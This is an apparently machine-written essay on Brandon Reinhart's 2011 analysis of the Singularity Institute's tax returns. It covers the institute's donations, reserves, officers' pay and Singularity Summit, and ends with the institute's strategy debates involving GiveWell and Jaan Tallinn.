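# Brandon Reinhart's 2011 Examination of the Singularity Institute

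## The institute, the donor and the tax filings

*SIAI - An Examination* analyzes the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American charity that worked on risks from artificial intelligence. Brandon Reinhart, a game developer, wrote the analysis while deciding whether to donate, and published it on the discussion site LessWrong on 2 May 2011. He used the institute's publicly available tax returns for 2002 to 2009 to judge how it raised and spent its funds. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

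### The institute in spring 2011

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its early tax returns, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was its name for a highly capable AI whose goals are compatible with human values. The institute reworded this purpose in 2007 and again in 2010, when it put the theory of safe self-improving AI first and added research, community building and humanity's odds of surviving future technology. The change matters to a donor because progress in theory and community building is much harder to check from outside than whether a charity has built the machine it promised.

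By spring 2011 the institute had a small staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. Michael Vassar had been president since February 2009, Amy Willey Labenz was chief operating officer, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation with the institute, which Open Philanthropy (2011) keeps online, Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. He also planned to attend a conference on artificial general intelligence at Google, hoping to make the connections he would need to assemble a Friendly AI team later. So eleven years after its founding, the institute was still some way from having the team its original purpose required.

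LessWrong was closely tied to the institute. Yudkowsky started the site in February 2009 with essays he had first written for Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by Robin Hanson. The institute described LessWrong as a key place to recruit. It also ran a Visiting Fellows Program, which housed students and others while they worked on projects, and many participants had first heard of the institute through LessWrong. Reinhart was therefore publishing in front of the institute's own staff and supporters, who knew enough to correct him but were hardly neutral.

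GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasons, offered donors a short outside opinion of the institute in *Singularity Summit* (2010), posted on 29 June. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was "a strong opportunity for a donor to accomplish good". He said he had little to go on, having read LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and spoken with Vassar. He was open to changing his mind in either direction and planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit, the institute's annual public conference.

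Karnofsky clarified his position in the comments. A reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether even a small reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) wouldn't do more good than any charity that helps people alive today. Karnofsky accepted this as literally stated, but denied that it was a reason to fund the existing charities working to reduce that risk. He was not convinced that any proposal he had heard would have a non-negligible effect on survival, by which he meant an effect larger than what everyday good works achieve. The effect also had to be well enough supported that the donor was not falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to oblige you to pay him.

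Nick Beckstead answered that a vote in some swing states has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet it would be odd to call voting a Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point would lower it, on average, by one in a billion, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not trouble him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no figure he trusted for the institute's chance of success, and he could not comfortably put that chance above any threshold. He granted that someone confident of a chance above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion.

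A tax return can't settle that dispute, but it can show a donor whether a charity spends within its income and who funds it. Few people on LessWrong seem to have checked before April 2011.

### The Girl Scout example

A post by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on the site, prompted Reinhart's examination. In *Are Girl Scout Cookies Deliciously Evil?*, posted on 24 April 2011, gwern complained that people kept asking questions about the institute that they could have answered from its filings. To show how, he linked to his own essay on the Girl Scouts' finances. He thought well of GiveWell but wanted readers to be able to investigate a charity without simply trusting GiveWell's recommendations. He left the institute's filings "as an exercise for the reader".

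The essay *Girl Scouts & Good Corporate Governance* starts from a suspicion that the national office was enriching itself from cookie sales. Before opening the tax return, gwern wrote that if the suspicion was right, he expected to find a chief executive paid more than $300,000, substantial benefits and a large staff. He would also consider it a major red flag if people moved between the Girl Scouts and their two licensed bakers. He made the predictions first because a reader who already has a theory can usually interpret the numbers to fit it.

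The 2009 return supported part of the suspicion. The chief executive received $498,410, and the organization ran a $17 million deficit. But the royalties, which gwern took to be the cookie money, came to about $8.1 million, half of his earlier estimate and far less than the office earned from membership dues. The organization also reported no business dealings with former employees. He concluded that the local councils, not the national office, were keeping most of the cookie revenue, and that he had been too easily persuaded by a neat story. He could not explain some entries, including $11.8 million of spending labeled only "Other".

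### What a Form 990 can and cannot show

Gwern was reading a Form 990, the yearly public return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, assets and officers' pay. Small charities may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ. The full form also has space for the charity to describe its programs and list the cost of each. The charity fills in the form itself and can file it without having an outside accountant audit its accounts. A reader can therefore catch sums that don't add up, but can't tell from the form whether a plausible figure is true.

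Karnofsky had a low opinion of the form. In GiveWell's *Don't talk to me about the Form 990*, he described searching the returns of hundreds of charities for ones that worked in Africa. About 95% of the time, international charities did not name the countries they worked in, even in the fields for purpose and accomplishments. Most evaluators relied on the form anyway because it was the only information publicly available for every public charity. *The Trouble With Charity Navigator* (2012) makes a similar complaint about the best-known rating site, which used financial data from the forms to cover many charities quickly but did not rate them on what a donation does.

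Relying on tax returns was a serious limitation in examining the Singularity Institute. A return shows a research fellow's salary to the dollar but almost nothing about the quality of the research. Reinhart acknowledged in his conclusion that "Tax documents can only tell us so much."

### Reinhart's reasons and disclosures

The evidence for Reinhart's involvement in the game industry comes from his own writing. In the examination, he attributed a wrong guess about the Singularity Summit to his experience with game-industry conferences. In later LessWrong comments, under the account Brandon_Reinhart, he described his model of what makes game projects succeed or fail. He had no background in charity accounts, and he warned in the draft of his analysis, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), that this was his first time looking at such "somewhat hairy" documents.

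Reinhart became interested in the institute after reading about its Visiting Fellows Program and then its Rationality Boot Camp, a course meant to train people to reason better. He was worried about existential risk and felt he should be doing more. On the page announcing a shorter "mini-boot camp", he pledged enough money to send one person. That seemed a small cost for the possible benefit, but he wasn't sure whether to go further. After reading a post by gwern, he was persuaded that he could easily get better information before deciding.

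Reinhart opens the examination by disclosing that he had no affiliation with the institute, had never donated to it, and had made the boot camp pledge before he began writing. He also says that his opinion became favorable as he worked: "I cannot hide this belief in my writing. I simply have it." His stated goal was to give people what they needed to decide for themselves.

Though unaffiliated with the institute, Reinhart was already involved in the LessWrong community. The posts listed under BrandonReinhart, the account he used at the time, include an announcement for a LessWrong meetup in Seattle that February. He shared the community's concerns and had promised the institute money but not yet donated. His research led him to conclude that he should give more than he had pledged. He later reported sending a donation during MIRI's winter fundraiser of 2015, and MIRI's *Top Contributors*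 credits a Brandon Reinhart with $50,050 in all.

This is a reason for more caution about Reinhart's judgments than about his figures, which anyone could check against the same tax returns. For example, he described the institute's spending as "highly efficient", which tax returns can't establish.

### From draft to examination

Reinhart took the returns from GuideStar and the Foundation Center, two services that collect charity filings. The institute had filed the full Form 990 for 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009, and the shorter 990-EZ for 2002 to 2004 and for 2008. He had nothing for 2000 or 2001 and left those rows of his spreadsheet empty. The return for 2010 was not yet available.

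He then entered the figures and sorted them into categories to chart across the years. He divided income into public support (donations), program service revenue (what the institute earned from its own activities), investment interest and everything else. Spending categories included grants, officers' pay, contracts, travel and program services. The charts make eight years of forms quick to read, but they lose some precision. For instance, the institute reported that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577, but it split that total across several sections of the return, so no single column on the chart shows the conference's full cost.

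The most useful part of the method was also the simplest. For each year,

*expected closing balance = opening balance + income − spending*

and the expected figure should match both the closing balance on that year's return and the opening balance on the next. Where it didn't, Reinhart noted a discrepancy and looked for the cause. The 2004 return closed at $32,445.76 when the sums came to $32,450.41. The 2005 return opened with the correct amount, so he put the difference down to a typo. He gave its size as $4.86, although his own two figures differ by $4.65. The money is trivial, but the slip is a reminder that the examination needed checking as much as the filings did.

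Reinhart found a larger mismatch between the returns for 2005 and 2006. On paper, the institute began 2006 with $95,105, which was $70,179 less than the $165,284 he expected. Later returns showed the values he expected, and he concluded that the gap was a reporting error and that no money was missing. The 2009 balance was also lower than expected, but that was because of a theft the institute had reported.

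Reinhart published the draft while still unsure of much of this. Its LessWrong timestamp is 08:35 UTC on 26 April 2011, about 35 hours after gwern's post, though Reinhart's own revision history starts on 25 April. He wrote "Someone else please verify" beside each of the two apparent filing errors and asked readers to criticize the work to help improve it. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he had never received the pay the draft listed for him, and Reinhart corrected the figure. By 27 April, Reinhart had expanded the tables on income, expenses, officers' pay and large donors.

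Reinhart posted the finished version at 07:08 UTC on 2 May, just under six days after the draft. He had added the two items on his to-do list, an analysis of the institute's programs and an index of its milestones, and had removed the draft's question marks after "Filing Error" and "Theft". The draft had ended with ideas for how LessWrong readers could raise money for the institute, such as writing grant applications or selling software. He replaced these with suggestions for the institute and a list of questions for a deeper investigation.

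Reinhart already viewed the institute favorably when he wrote the draft. He said in it that he was not yet a supporter but that his findings had "greatly increased the probability" of his donating, and he was proposing task forces to raise funds. The extra week gave him more evidence and better figures, but it's hard to see it as a test that the institute might have failed. To his credit, he reported that several of his initial expectations had been wrong, but unlike gwern, he presented those expectations only after the results.

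For some of the newest material, Reinhart relied on the institute's word rather than tax returns, at least until the next return came out. He took the 2010 donations from the institute's public donor list, and a 2006 gift from the investor Peter Thiel from a discussion with the institute. He also believed, based on conversations with its members, that 2010 had been the best year yet for donations. In December 2011 he added a note at the top of the examination saying that an update with the 2010 figures was in progress.

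## What the filings showed about the institute's money

Apart from the theft, the 2006 mismatch was the only potentially serious accounting problem in the returns. The $70,179 gap was almost three quarters of the $95,105 the institute reported having at the start of that year. Reinhart had to explain it before he could rely much on the other figures.

### The balance checks

Reinhart looked in the 2005 return for spending that could explain the gap between that year's closing balance and the lower 2006 opening balance. The institute had estimated its program costs there at $72,000, and he concluded that it had left most of this amount out of its itemized expenses. If so, the 2005 closing balance was too high and the 2006 opening balance was right. The gap is $1,821 smaller than the estimate, which could easily be off by that much. Reinhart had only the returns, and confirming his explanation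 would require the institute's own books.

The 2004 error was only a few dollars. The institute seemed to have added up its closing balance incorrectly, but the balance sheet on the same return matched the wrong total, so Reinhart couldn't tell where the error began.

An invented expense would pass these checks if the charity included it in every total. The theft appeared on the 2009 return only because the institute had discovered and reported it.

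ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* tabulates the returns from 2010 onward, so anyone can run the same check on later years. The institute began 2011 with $439,831, took in $946,356 and spent $955,744. That leaves $430,443, which matches the closing balance it reported. For 2012, the reported balance is $2,000 higher than the same calculation gives. This need not be an error, because a charity's net assets can also change for other reasons, such as a rise in the value of its investments.

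### Donations and reserves

Donations rose throughout the period and jumped in 2006. From December 2005 to February 2006, the institute ran a fundraiser in which Peter Thiel matched up to $100,000 in gifts. Timelines records that other donors gave enough to claim the full match, and that Thiel became an important funder at that time.

Reinhart attributed the growth after 2006 to a few large donors. In 2007, Thiel gave about $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts totaled $323,000, most of the year's donations. Reinhart warned in the draft that the institute would have to cut services if it lost any major donor, and he wanted its budget to be larger than any one person's annual gift. In February 2011, the institute told GiveWell that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the past year, according to notes kept by Open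 Philanthropy.

Reinhart acknowledged that his list of donors was incomplete. He took most of the names from the 2009 return, which disclosed large gifts going back to 2006, and left out known gifts below $5,000. For 2010 he used the public donor list. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, explained in the comments that he had compiled that list from thousands of PayPal records, which mixed donations with payments for the Summit. Reinhart's list is good evidence that large donors mattered, but it gives little indication of how many small donors there were.

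Reinhart found that the institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, when it appeared to be spending the extra money from 2007. He took the growth in its assets as a sign that it used its funds well without overspending. But assets stopped growing in 2008 because of the deficit, and the draft says they would have grown again in 2009 if not for the theft. So 2009 counts as a surplus year only if the stolen money isn't counted as spending. A surplus also isn't evidence that a charity uses its money well, since a charity that spent none of its donations would have a large one.

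Reinhart also found that the institute had less than a year's spending in reserve and suggested building up a full year's. Subtracting the 2010 surplus from the closing balance on that year's return leaves about $169,600 at the end of 2009, or roughly three months of spending at the 2010 rate. He called the institute's financial position "sound", which seems generous for a charity that had so little in reserve and depended on a few donors.

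The table gives the next three years, from ProPublica's figures. The last column divides the closing balance by that year's average monthly spending.

| Year | Donations | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | 8.2 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 5.4 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | 6.9 |

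Reinhart correctly expected 2010 to be a strong year. Donations rose by about 75% from the $432,139 in gifts the institute had reported for 2009. But in 2011 donations fell by 12% while spending rose by almost half, and the institute ran a small deficit. At the end of 2012 it still didn't have the one-year reserve he had recommended.

### Officers' pay and the $180,000 error

From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. In 2006 it began reporting its key officers' pay as salaries. Their total pay rose sharply that year and then fell steadily, even as donations grew. Reinhart inferred that the institute was managing its money carefully and putting more of it into programs.

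The decline is weaker evidence than he made it sound. He noted in the draft that his chart still needed to reflect how long each officer had served. When an officer leaves partway through a year, the total falls even if the institute isn't trying to save money, and Timelines records that the executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in early 2009. Yudkowsky's salary rose by 20% in 2008. The decline also didn't last. ProPublica lists executive pay of $201,200 for 2010 and $293,547 for 2011, about 31% of spending in each year.

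The draft's worst error was about Yudkowsky's pay for 2009. Reinhart wrote that Yudkowsky appeared to have received $83,934 for completing the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality, in addition to his listed pay of $95,550. The two would have totaled $179,484.

The institute listed $83,934 next to a description of Yudkowsky finishing the Sequences and turning them into a book. Reinhart mistook this for a bonus, but it was the cost of a program that consisted largely of Yudkowsky's work. The mistake is easy to make because the same salary can appear on the form both in the list of officers' pay and in the cost of a program. Reinhart later explained that adding up the program section would have shown him that he was counting some money twice.

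Some readers were appalled. One who had donated before called it "pretty shocking and the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Another thought the sum ludicrous and calculated that each dollar donated could equally be described as a 28-cent raise for someone already earning $180,000. A third reader pointed out that this calculation holds only if the institute spends new money in the same proportions as old money, which it surely wouldn't.

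Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary. Reinhart apologized and, according to his revision history, corrected the draft the day he posted it. Yudkowsky answered that he had written "without malice". The reader who had objected to the 28 cents gave the institute $10, partly to punish himself for his bias. Gwern, who had skimmed the filings earlier, said that nothing else in the draft struck him as wrong.

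The corrected figure was $95,550, which Yudkowsky also thought too high. He recalled that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary early, which put it in the 2009 tax year. He said his actual salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. Reinhart added this explanation to the examination.

The figures fit well with Yudkowsky having received thirteen months' pay in 2009. Divided by thirteen, $95,550 is exactly $7,350 a month, or $88,200 for a normal year. In the draft, Reinhart had calculated that Yudkowsky's pay rose by 7.8% in 2009, which implies about $88,600 for 2008. The two annual figures are within half a percent of each other, as expected if his salary barely changed.

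A 7.8% raise would also have produced $95,550, so this isn't proof. Reinhart saw that the 2010 return would provide a better test, because it should include only eleven monthly payments. At $7,350 each, those total $80,850, close to the roughly $80,000 a year that the institute told GiveWell it paid Yudkowsky. ProPublica's table has only the combined total for executives that year, so it can't settle the matter. Still, the payroll explanation is more likely than a raise that happened to equal almost exactly one month's pay.

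### Was the salary too high?

Reinhart thought it reasonable to compare Yudkowsky with professional software developers, and believed Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more in private industry. Several readers objected that Yudkowsky wasn't working as a programmer. One had seen no sign that his coding skills were especially strong, and noted that the institute was then looking for mathematical breadth rather than coding skill. Another suggested comparing him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers instead.

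One critic proposed testing the market price of Yudkowsky's and Vassar's skills by having the institute employ them half-time at half pay while they spent the other half of their time in ordinary jobs. This would also guard against a familiar problem in organizations, where people who are good at internal politics build themselves comfortable positions while producing little.

The main reply was that the test would measure the wrong thing. Suppose a bored chief executive, used to earning millions, took Yudkowsky's job at half the salary. The institute would have hired someone with a far higher market value, but donors would have no reason to think the risk from AI had fallen. This seems right, and it counts against Reinhart's comparison as much as against the critic's test. A programmer's wage might show what Yudkowsky was giving up, but not what his work was worth to a donor. The critic's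 worry remains because the replies offered no better way to check whether the institute was getting value for the salary. Reinhart had noted in the draft that the filings didn't indicate how the institute reviewed performance or set pay.

Cost of living was a better defense of Yudkowsky's salary. He said it roughly matched his spending, mainly on housing and food for two people in an expensive area, and that he wasn't saving for retirement. He declined to discuss his household spending further, saying he didn't want other people to vote on it. Reinhart suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper, where below-market pay would go further. Other readers replied that it needed to be near its donors and collaborators, and that frequent flights would use up much of the savings.

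It was also unclear how many hours the salary covered. According to the draft, Yudkowsky and Vassar both reported working 60 hours a week, but a commenter on the finished version wrote that the 2009 return listed 40 for Vassar. For Yudkowsky, $88,200 would be about $42 an hour at 40 hours a week and $28 at 60.

Yudkowsky defended his pay on different grounds. He said he was "on the critical path for our organizational mission", and that a smaller income would force him to spend time and energy on getting by. He added that, if all went well, future intergalactic civilizations would think it incredibly stupid to have saved money this way. One reader found this self-important. The practical part of the argument is reasonable, because if all other work has to wait for one person's, slowing that person down to save a few thousand dollars is a bad trade. But a donor would first have to believe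 that Yudkowsky's work was that important, and his salary doesn't show that it was.

### Reinhart's expectations and the limits of the returns

Reinhart said he had begun with four expectations and was "off base on all counts". He had thought, without much confidence, that the institute was losing money. He hadn't expected the Summit to make money, but it did in 2010. He had guessed that Yudkowsky earned around $70,000 and that most of the institute's income came from small donations by enthusiasts.

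Two of these four surprises favored the institute. The donor base was much narrower than he had predicted, and he admitted that he "must have been out to lunch" on that point. He described Yudkowsky's pay as "slightly more" than he had thought, although $88,200 is 26% above his guess. The guess would have been close for 2007, since the draft's percentages imply a salary of about $74,000 that year. The draft's version of the list doesn't include his expectation that the institute as a whole was losing money, so it's hard to know how firmly he had held it beforehand.

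The filings support Reinhart's main financial conclusions. The institute usually took in more than it spent, relied heavily on a few people and had thin reserves. Those conclusions assume that the institute reported its figures honestly, and there was little outside checking at the time. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an outside accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015, and full audits, which are more thorough, from 2016. It lists neither for the years Reinhart examined.

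The returns do not show whether the institute's allocation of funds was "highly efficient", as Reinhart claimed. Efficiency depends on how much a charity achieves for what it spends, and the returns give only the spending with any precision. Reinhart reasoned that most of a donation would go to "actual work", by which he meant salaries and events such as the Visiting Fellows Program, but this too describes only spending. He also judged that the institute was more productive in 2009 than in 2008, and spent less, because it had held a larger Summit and started the fellows program. He had no measure of how much either activity had done to reduce existential risk.

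Reinhart recognized part of this problem. He asked the institute to itemize its program expenses in more detail and to tell supporters more about what its researchers were doing. One commenter welcomed the examination but would have preferred more analysis of whether the spending was useful.

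## How Reinhart judged the programs, output and strategy

Reinhart knew more about the Singularity Summit than about any of the institute's other programs, and he based most of his case for the institute's usefulness on it.

### The Singularity Summit

The institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The first was at Stanford, and later ones were in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. According to the examination, the conference was free until 2008, when the institute began charging registration fees and accepting sponsors. That is hard to reconcile with Reinhart's revenue figures, in which the Summit was already earning money in 2007, and he didn't explain the discrepancy.

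In the draft, Reinhart described the Summit as "roughly breaking even". Six days later, he wrote that it had produced a surplus in 2010. The 2010 return wasn't yet available to him, so he probably got this from the institute, which had told GiveWell in February that the Summit was slightly revenue-positive. The institute's total income in 2010 exceeded its donations by about $159,000, but that figure doesn't subtract the Summit's costs, so it can't confirm a surplus.

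Reinhart reasoned that if the Summit paid for itself, its benefits were "effectively free". This leaves out the staff time spent organizing it, which could have gone to research. The institute seems to have been careful with cash. Reinhart had joked about "fancy tablecloths", and a commenter replied that in 2010 the institute had served food at nearby Boudin because the hotel's catering cost more.

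His larger claim was that the Summit reduced existential risk. In his account, it draws a crowd and press coverage, which gets people used to ideas that would otherwise alarm them. He relied on Yudkowsky's "future shock levels", which rank ideas about the future by how far they lie beyond what someone already accepts. An idea one level beyond produces enthusiasm, but one four levels beyond "can get you burned at the stake". As the ideas become respectable, experts who were interested but feared social condemnation start working on them. Attendees also meet people who can join the work or pay for it. The added research and money make a catastrophe less likely. Reinhart concluded that losing the Summit "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future".

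Reinhart had evidence that the Summit reached an audience. The tax returns gave estimates of attendance, the recordings had hundreds of thousands of viewers online, and *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *Time* had all run articles about it. He assumed that this attention led to further benefits, but he named no expert who had taken up the subject because of the Summit, and no donation or collaboration that began there. He did acknowledge that conferences are hard to evaluate because many of their benefits come later.

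Other people's evidence on the later steps is mixed. Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the institute's staff that September, credited the Summit with bringing in people such as the philosopher David Chalmers, who went on to make significant academic contributions. That is at least one example of what Reinhart meant. But Karnofsky had told the institute in February that many impressive people spoke at the Summit and few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

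The last step is the most doubtful. Publicity about powerful AI can attract people who want to build it as well as people who want to make it safe, and Reinhart didn't consider this. Ian Turner, a reader of GiveWell's blog, had raised the general problem in August 2010, when he asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk ended up causing the end of life.

One commenter on the examination defended the Summit on more modest grounds, arguing that even someone who thinks a technological singularity very unlikely could value it for spreading interesting ideas and getting people from different fields to think together. The commenter had believed the Summit lost money and would have supported it anyway. This is a good reason to hold a conference, but a much weaker reason to fund a charity whose purpose is preventing human extinction.

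### Milestones and the Visiting Fellows Program

Reinhart also listed what the institute did from 2005 to 2009. The early entries include Yudkowsky's essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* and his chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Later the institute started a blog, an interview series and a summer intern program. The list is longest for 2009, when Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, LessWrong launched and the Visiting Fellows Program began.

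For 2009, Reinhart listed five papers and five talks. Staff and associates had presented four of the papers, on subjects such as machine ethics and arms control, at philosophy and computing conferences. Four of the talks took place at the institute's own Summit. Reinhart copied the list from another page without assessing the work or saying whether anyone outside the institute had used the papers. He listed "Fundraising efforts expand significantly" as a milestone alongside publications.

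The 2009 list is also a poor guide to what the Visiting Fellows Program produced. Reinhart put it directly below his statement that students in AI-related fields used the program to develop talks and papers. But the list includes talks by Yudkowsky and by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, and it identifies only one author, Peter de Blanc, as a visiting fellow. A reader can't tell from it what the institute would have produced without the program.

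GiveWell's notes are more informative. The program cost about $15,000 a month, which covered room and board and payments of $1,500 a month to some participants. Jasen Murray, who ran it, described it mainly as a way to bring interesting people to the institute for a few months, and said it had almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows were then working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

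Murray added that the Visiting Fellows Program would end in its current form in March 2011 and that the Rationality Boot Camp would follow in June. When Reinhart told donors in May that their money would go to "events like the Visiting Fellows Program", the institute had probably already stopped running the program in the form he praised.

So the commenter who wanted more analysis of whether the spending was useful had found a real gap. Another reader was reluctant to give "really substantial amounts" until the institute published its reasoning on disputed questions, such as whether AI would improve very suddenly. In conversation, Yudkowsky seemed to rely on many assumptions that this reader had never seen him explain in print. If they were wrong, the institute could be wasting its time.

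### Reinhart's advice

Reinhart urged the institute to build reserves, itemize its program costs and report more on its research. He also suggested moving to "a cheaper part of the planet", which drew the most disagreement. One reader proposed keeping the theorists somewhere cheap and employing a full-time networker in the Bay Area. Another didn't want to split a working community and make its members rely on email. In the comments on the draft, someone pointed out that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had moved from Florida to San Francisco in 2007 or 2008 to be near talent and large donors, and within a year or two was receiving gifts and grants worth millions. A critic answered that the institute did little software development, and that Thiel and its other large donors would probably keep giving wherever it was.

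Wikimedia is only one case, and Wikipedia was already famous. But the critic's answer applies only to existing donors. Reinhart also wanted the institute to depend less on a few large gifts, and leaving the Bay Area would have made it harder to find new donors.

Reinhart also advised donors to tell others about their giving. He thought this was "far more valuable" than giving quietly, because silent supporters can't coordinate. He asked critics to publish their reasons too. Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development that September, used the comments to ask for donations through its Facebook page, where the total was stuck at $9,606.01. According to a later comment, it had passed $10,000.

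Reinhart ended with questions that John Salvatier had helped him develop for a deeper investigation. He asked whether the institute was actively working on the research areas it had identified, whether it had a plan, and what it would do immediately if it had more money. The hardest question was "How will donors verify the value of SIAI core research work in coming years?"

Reinhart had no answer to the last question. His example of the institute carrying out its goals well was the Singularity Summit, which isn't research. One commenter suggested tracking LessWrong's growth, media coverage and site traffic. These measure how much attention the institute got, which could be high even if its research made no progress.

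### GiveWell's interview with the institute

In the February 2011 interview with Murray and others, GiveWell had already asked the institute about its research and its plans for new money. The staff put total expenses at about $500,000 a year. Four salaries made up $226,000 of that: about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for Amy Willey Labenz and $36,000 for Anna Salamon, who was working with Carl Shulman to publish the group's ideas in academia. At $15,000 a month, the fellows program would add $180,000 a year. The estimates were rough, but they gave donors a breakdown that Reinhart couldn't get from the returns.

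The institute described its main theoretical problem as how to build something that can keep modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal. Vassar was pursuing a different idea, the Persistent Problems Group, which would assemble experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition. The institute hoped the group would show that the institute was good at reasoning in general. Some LessWrong readers were surprised that a charity devoted to existential risk was considering the idea, and one asked why the group would do better than the people who already write survey papers.

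When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would let the institute do more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They mentioned the Persistent Problems Group, better living and working space, and a reserve for unexpected opportunities. A project to build a Friendly AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork. This is a problem for Reinhart's conclusion that he should donate more than he had pledged, because even if the institute had used its past income well, it couldn't yet say what additional donations would fund.

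Helm objected that the notes didn't represent the institute's position because Murray didn't know its plans or finances. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Willey Labenz had sent corrections before publication. The notes are therefore hard to dismiss as one employee's mistake.

Karnofsky's main doubt was about the team. He saw few impressive accomplishments, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He suggested patents, publications or commercial products as evidence. The institute said it was trying to publish more in academic journals. It attributed its thin record partly to changes of direction, such as Yudkowsky's decision to abandon Flare, a programming language he had been developing.

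### The dispute over secrecy

The institute was less willing to pursue patents and products. Publishing knowledge useful for building any advanced AI might help someone else build an unsafe one first. Karnofsky thought the institute could still release work in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing the question.

This started a long argument in the comments on the examination. One commenter called it "horrendously, terrifyingly, irrationally wrong" to develop a world-dominating AI in secret, without outside criticism. The commenter was more afraid of a "Friendly" AI that worked as intended and imposed one set of human values on the universe forever than of an AI that someone else built with ordinary care.

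Another commenter defended secrecy with some illustrative probabilities. The institute's AI would have a 20% chance of being Friendly, and anyone else's less than 1%. The institute had a 10% chance of finishing first if it kept its designs secret, but less than 1% if it published them. Rounding both of the "less than 1%" figures up to 1%, the chance that the first AI is Friendly is

*with secrecy: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 2.9%*

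*with openness: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1.2%*

Secrecy more than doubles the chance of safe AI, but only because the commenter assumed that publishing wouldn't make anyone else's AI safer. If publishing raised other developers' chance of building safe AI from 1% to 3%, openness would give the better overall chance, about 3.2%. A critic objected that the figures seemed to be "pulled out of thin air", and the commenter admitted to exaggerating them for effect. The comparison depends on whether other developers would use the institute's safety work, and nobody in the thread had evidence about that.

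As a compromise, one reader suggested publishing the work on an AI's values but not the work on how to make it powerful. But a Friendly AI has to keep its values while it rewrites itself, so the two kinds of work may be impossible to separate. Another reader argued that sharing is a credible sign of good intentions because it requires a sacrifice, and that it helps well-meaning groups find each other. The reply was that less scrupulous groups would take the published work and share nothing in return.

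Secrecy also created a more immediate problem for donors, because the more the institute withheld, the less they could check whether its research was any good.

### Karnofsky's conversation with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky pursued the question of research value with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor whom the institute had cited as one of its most impressive supporters. They spoke by phone on 10 May, eight days after Reinhart published the examination, and continued by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

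Karnofsky first asked whether the institute had produced specific papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn said his knowledge of its research was limited. He thought pointing out the problem was "by far" its most important contribution. He wanted to see more tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He also thought the institute had enough money for what it was already doing. So even a committed donor was giving mainly because the institute had identified the problem and because he trusted its staff, whom he vouched for as very intelligent.

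Karnofsky compared the research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that someone with a terminal illness doesn't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Amodei doubted the whole framework, saying the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened.

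In the emails, Karnofsky described an AI that would work like Google Maps. A user gives it a goal, and it predicts the results of possible actions and reports the best one. It takes no action itself, just as Google Maps doesn't drive the car. He thought an advanced AI would probably take this form. It could be very dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, but the institute's theory of friendliness wouldn't help with that.

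Tallinn replied that a programmer could easily add a loop that carries out whatever the system recommends. Developers would also be tempted to ask it how to improve its own code, and the prediction process might have harmful side effects. The institute's work would be nearly worthless only if the first advanced AI were of Karnofsky's type, had no side effects and were never used to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky didn't consider Tallinn's summary of his position exact, but agreed that it captured his major intuitions. He also thought narrower AI tools would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before any such system existed.

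This makes Reinhart's question about verifying research harder to answer, because a donor has to judge both whether the work is good and whether AI will develop in a way that makes it relevant. Karnofsky and Tallinn hardly discussed individual papers, yet they disagreed completely about the value of the research. Karnofsky returned to the subject in his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

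### Comparison with the Future of Humanity Institute

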